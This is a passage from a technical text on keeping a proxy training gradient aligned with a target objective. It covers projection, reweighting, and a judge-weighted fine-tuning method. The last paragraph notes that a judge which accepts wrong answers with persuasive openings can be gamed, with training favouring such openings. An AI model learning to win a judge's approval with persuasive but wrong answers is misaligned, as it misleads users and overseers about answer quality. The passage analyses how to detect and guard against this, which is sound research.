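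At the point (1.5, 0.75) in the two-parameter example, g_L = (−0.5, −0.25) and g_D = (−0.5, 4.5), and their inner product is −0.875. The projected proxy gradient is about (−0.52, −0.06). A step on it still moves x towards 2 but moves y only about a quarter as far as the unprojected step would. Without the g_D term, this step has no first-order effect on D, but D's curvature raises the risk slightly, by about 0.15η². The projection alone therefore prevents most of the harm but doesn't produce a decision gain.

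Minibatch noise can make the projection almost useless. If the estimate of g_D is mostly random noise in p dimensions, the projection removes only the part of g_L along a random direction, which on average holds 1/p of its squared length. With a million parameters, almost all of the conflict remains. Hsieh and colleagues therefore project against a moving average of recent gradients of the main loss, and their convergence proof for minibatch training relies on this average. The average must update faster than the parameters change, or it will reflect an earlier model. Adam can also undo the projection, because it rescales each parameter's update separately, and perpendicular vectors may not stay perpendicular after rescaling.

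### Reweighting examples and losses

A developer can also improve the direction of the proxy gradient by reweighting the examples. With the widely separated targets, equal weights give g_L = (−2, −1). Raising the second example's weight from 50 to 60.4 per cent gives (−2.5, 0), which is parallel to g_D = (−2, 0). If the developer keeps these weights, training ends at (2.5, 0), where D is 0.125 instead of 3. The new weights don't remove the mismatch everywhere, so the developer would have to recompute them during training to reach D = 0. The developer also needs g_D to find the weights.

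Some methods use rewards to set the weights without comparing gradients, as in the reweighted distillation described earlier. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues, 2026) combines supervised fine-tuning with a policy gradient from a language-model judge that scores properties such as safety. For each prompt, the method samples several responses and uses the mean and spread of their scores to set the balance between the two terms. This is meant to give the judge more influence when scores are low or vary widely, and to leave ordinary fine-tuning mostly unchanged when the responses already score well. If all responses score badly, the model trains on a refusal or an admission of uncertainty instead.

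Bhatt and colleagues report fewer harmful and invented answers without a loss of task performance. But their weights depend on the scores, not on the inner product of the gradients, so an individual step isn't guaranteed to improve the judge's score, even to first order. If the supervised gradient opposes the judge's gradient and is much larger, it can still dominate the combined step.

Skipping and projection protect whichever objective supplies the gradient g_D. When that objective is a judge's score, they may not protect the task reward. For example, if the judge accepts wrong answers that open persuasively, both rules can allow a proxy step that makes such openings more common. Averaging more samples reduces the noise in the judge's gradient but not this bias. To detect the bias, a developer has to score some of the trial steps with a measure of the task reward that doesn't depend on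 the judge.
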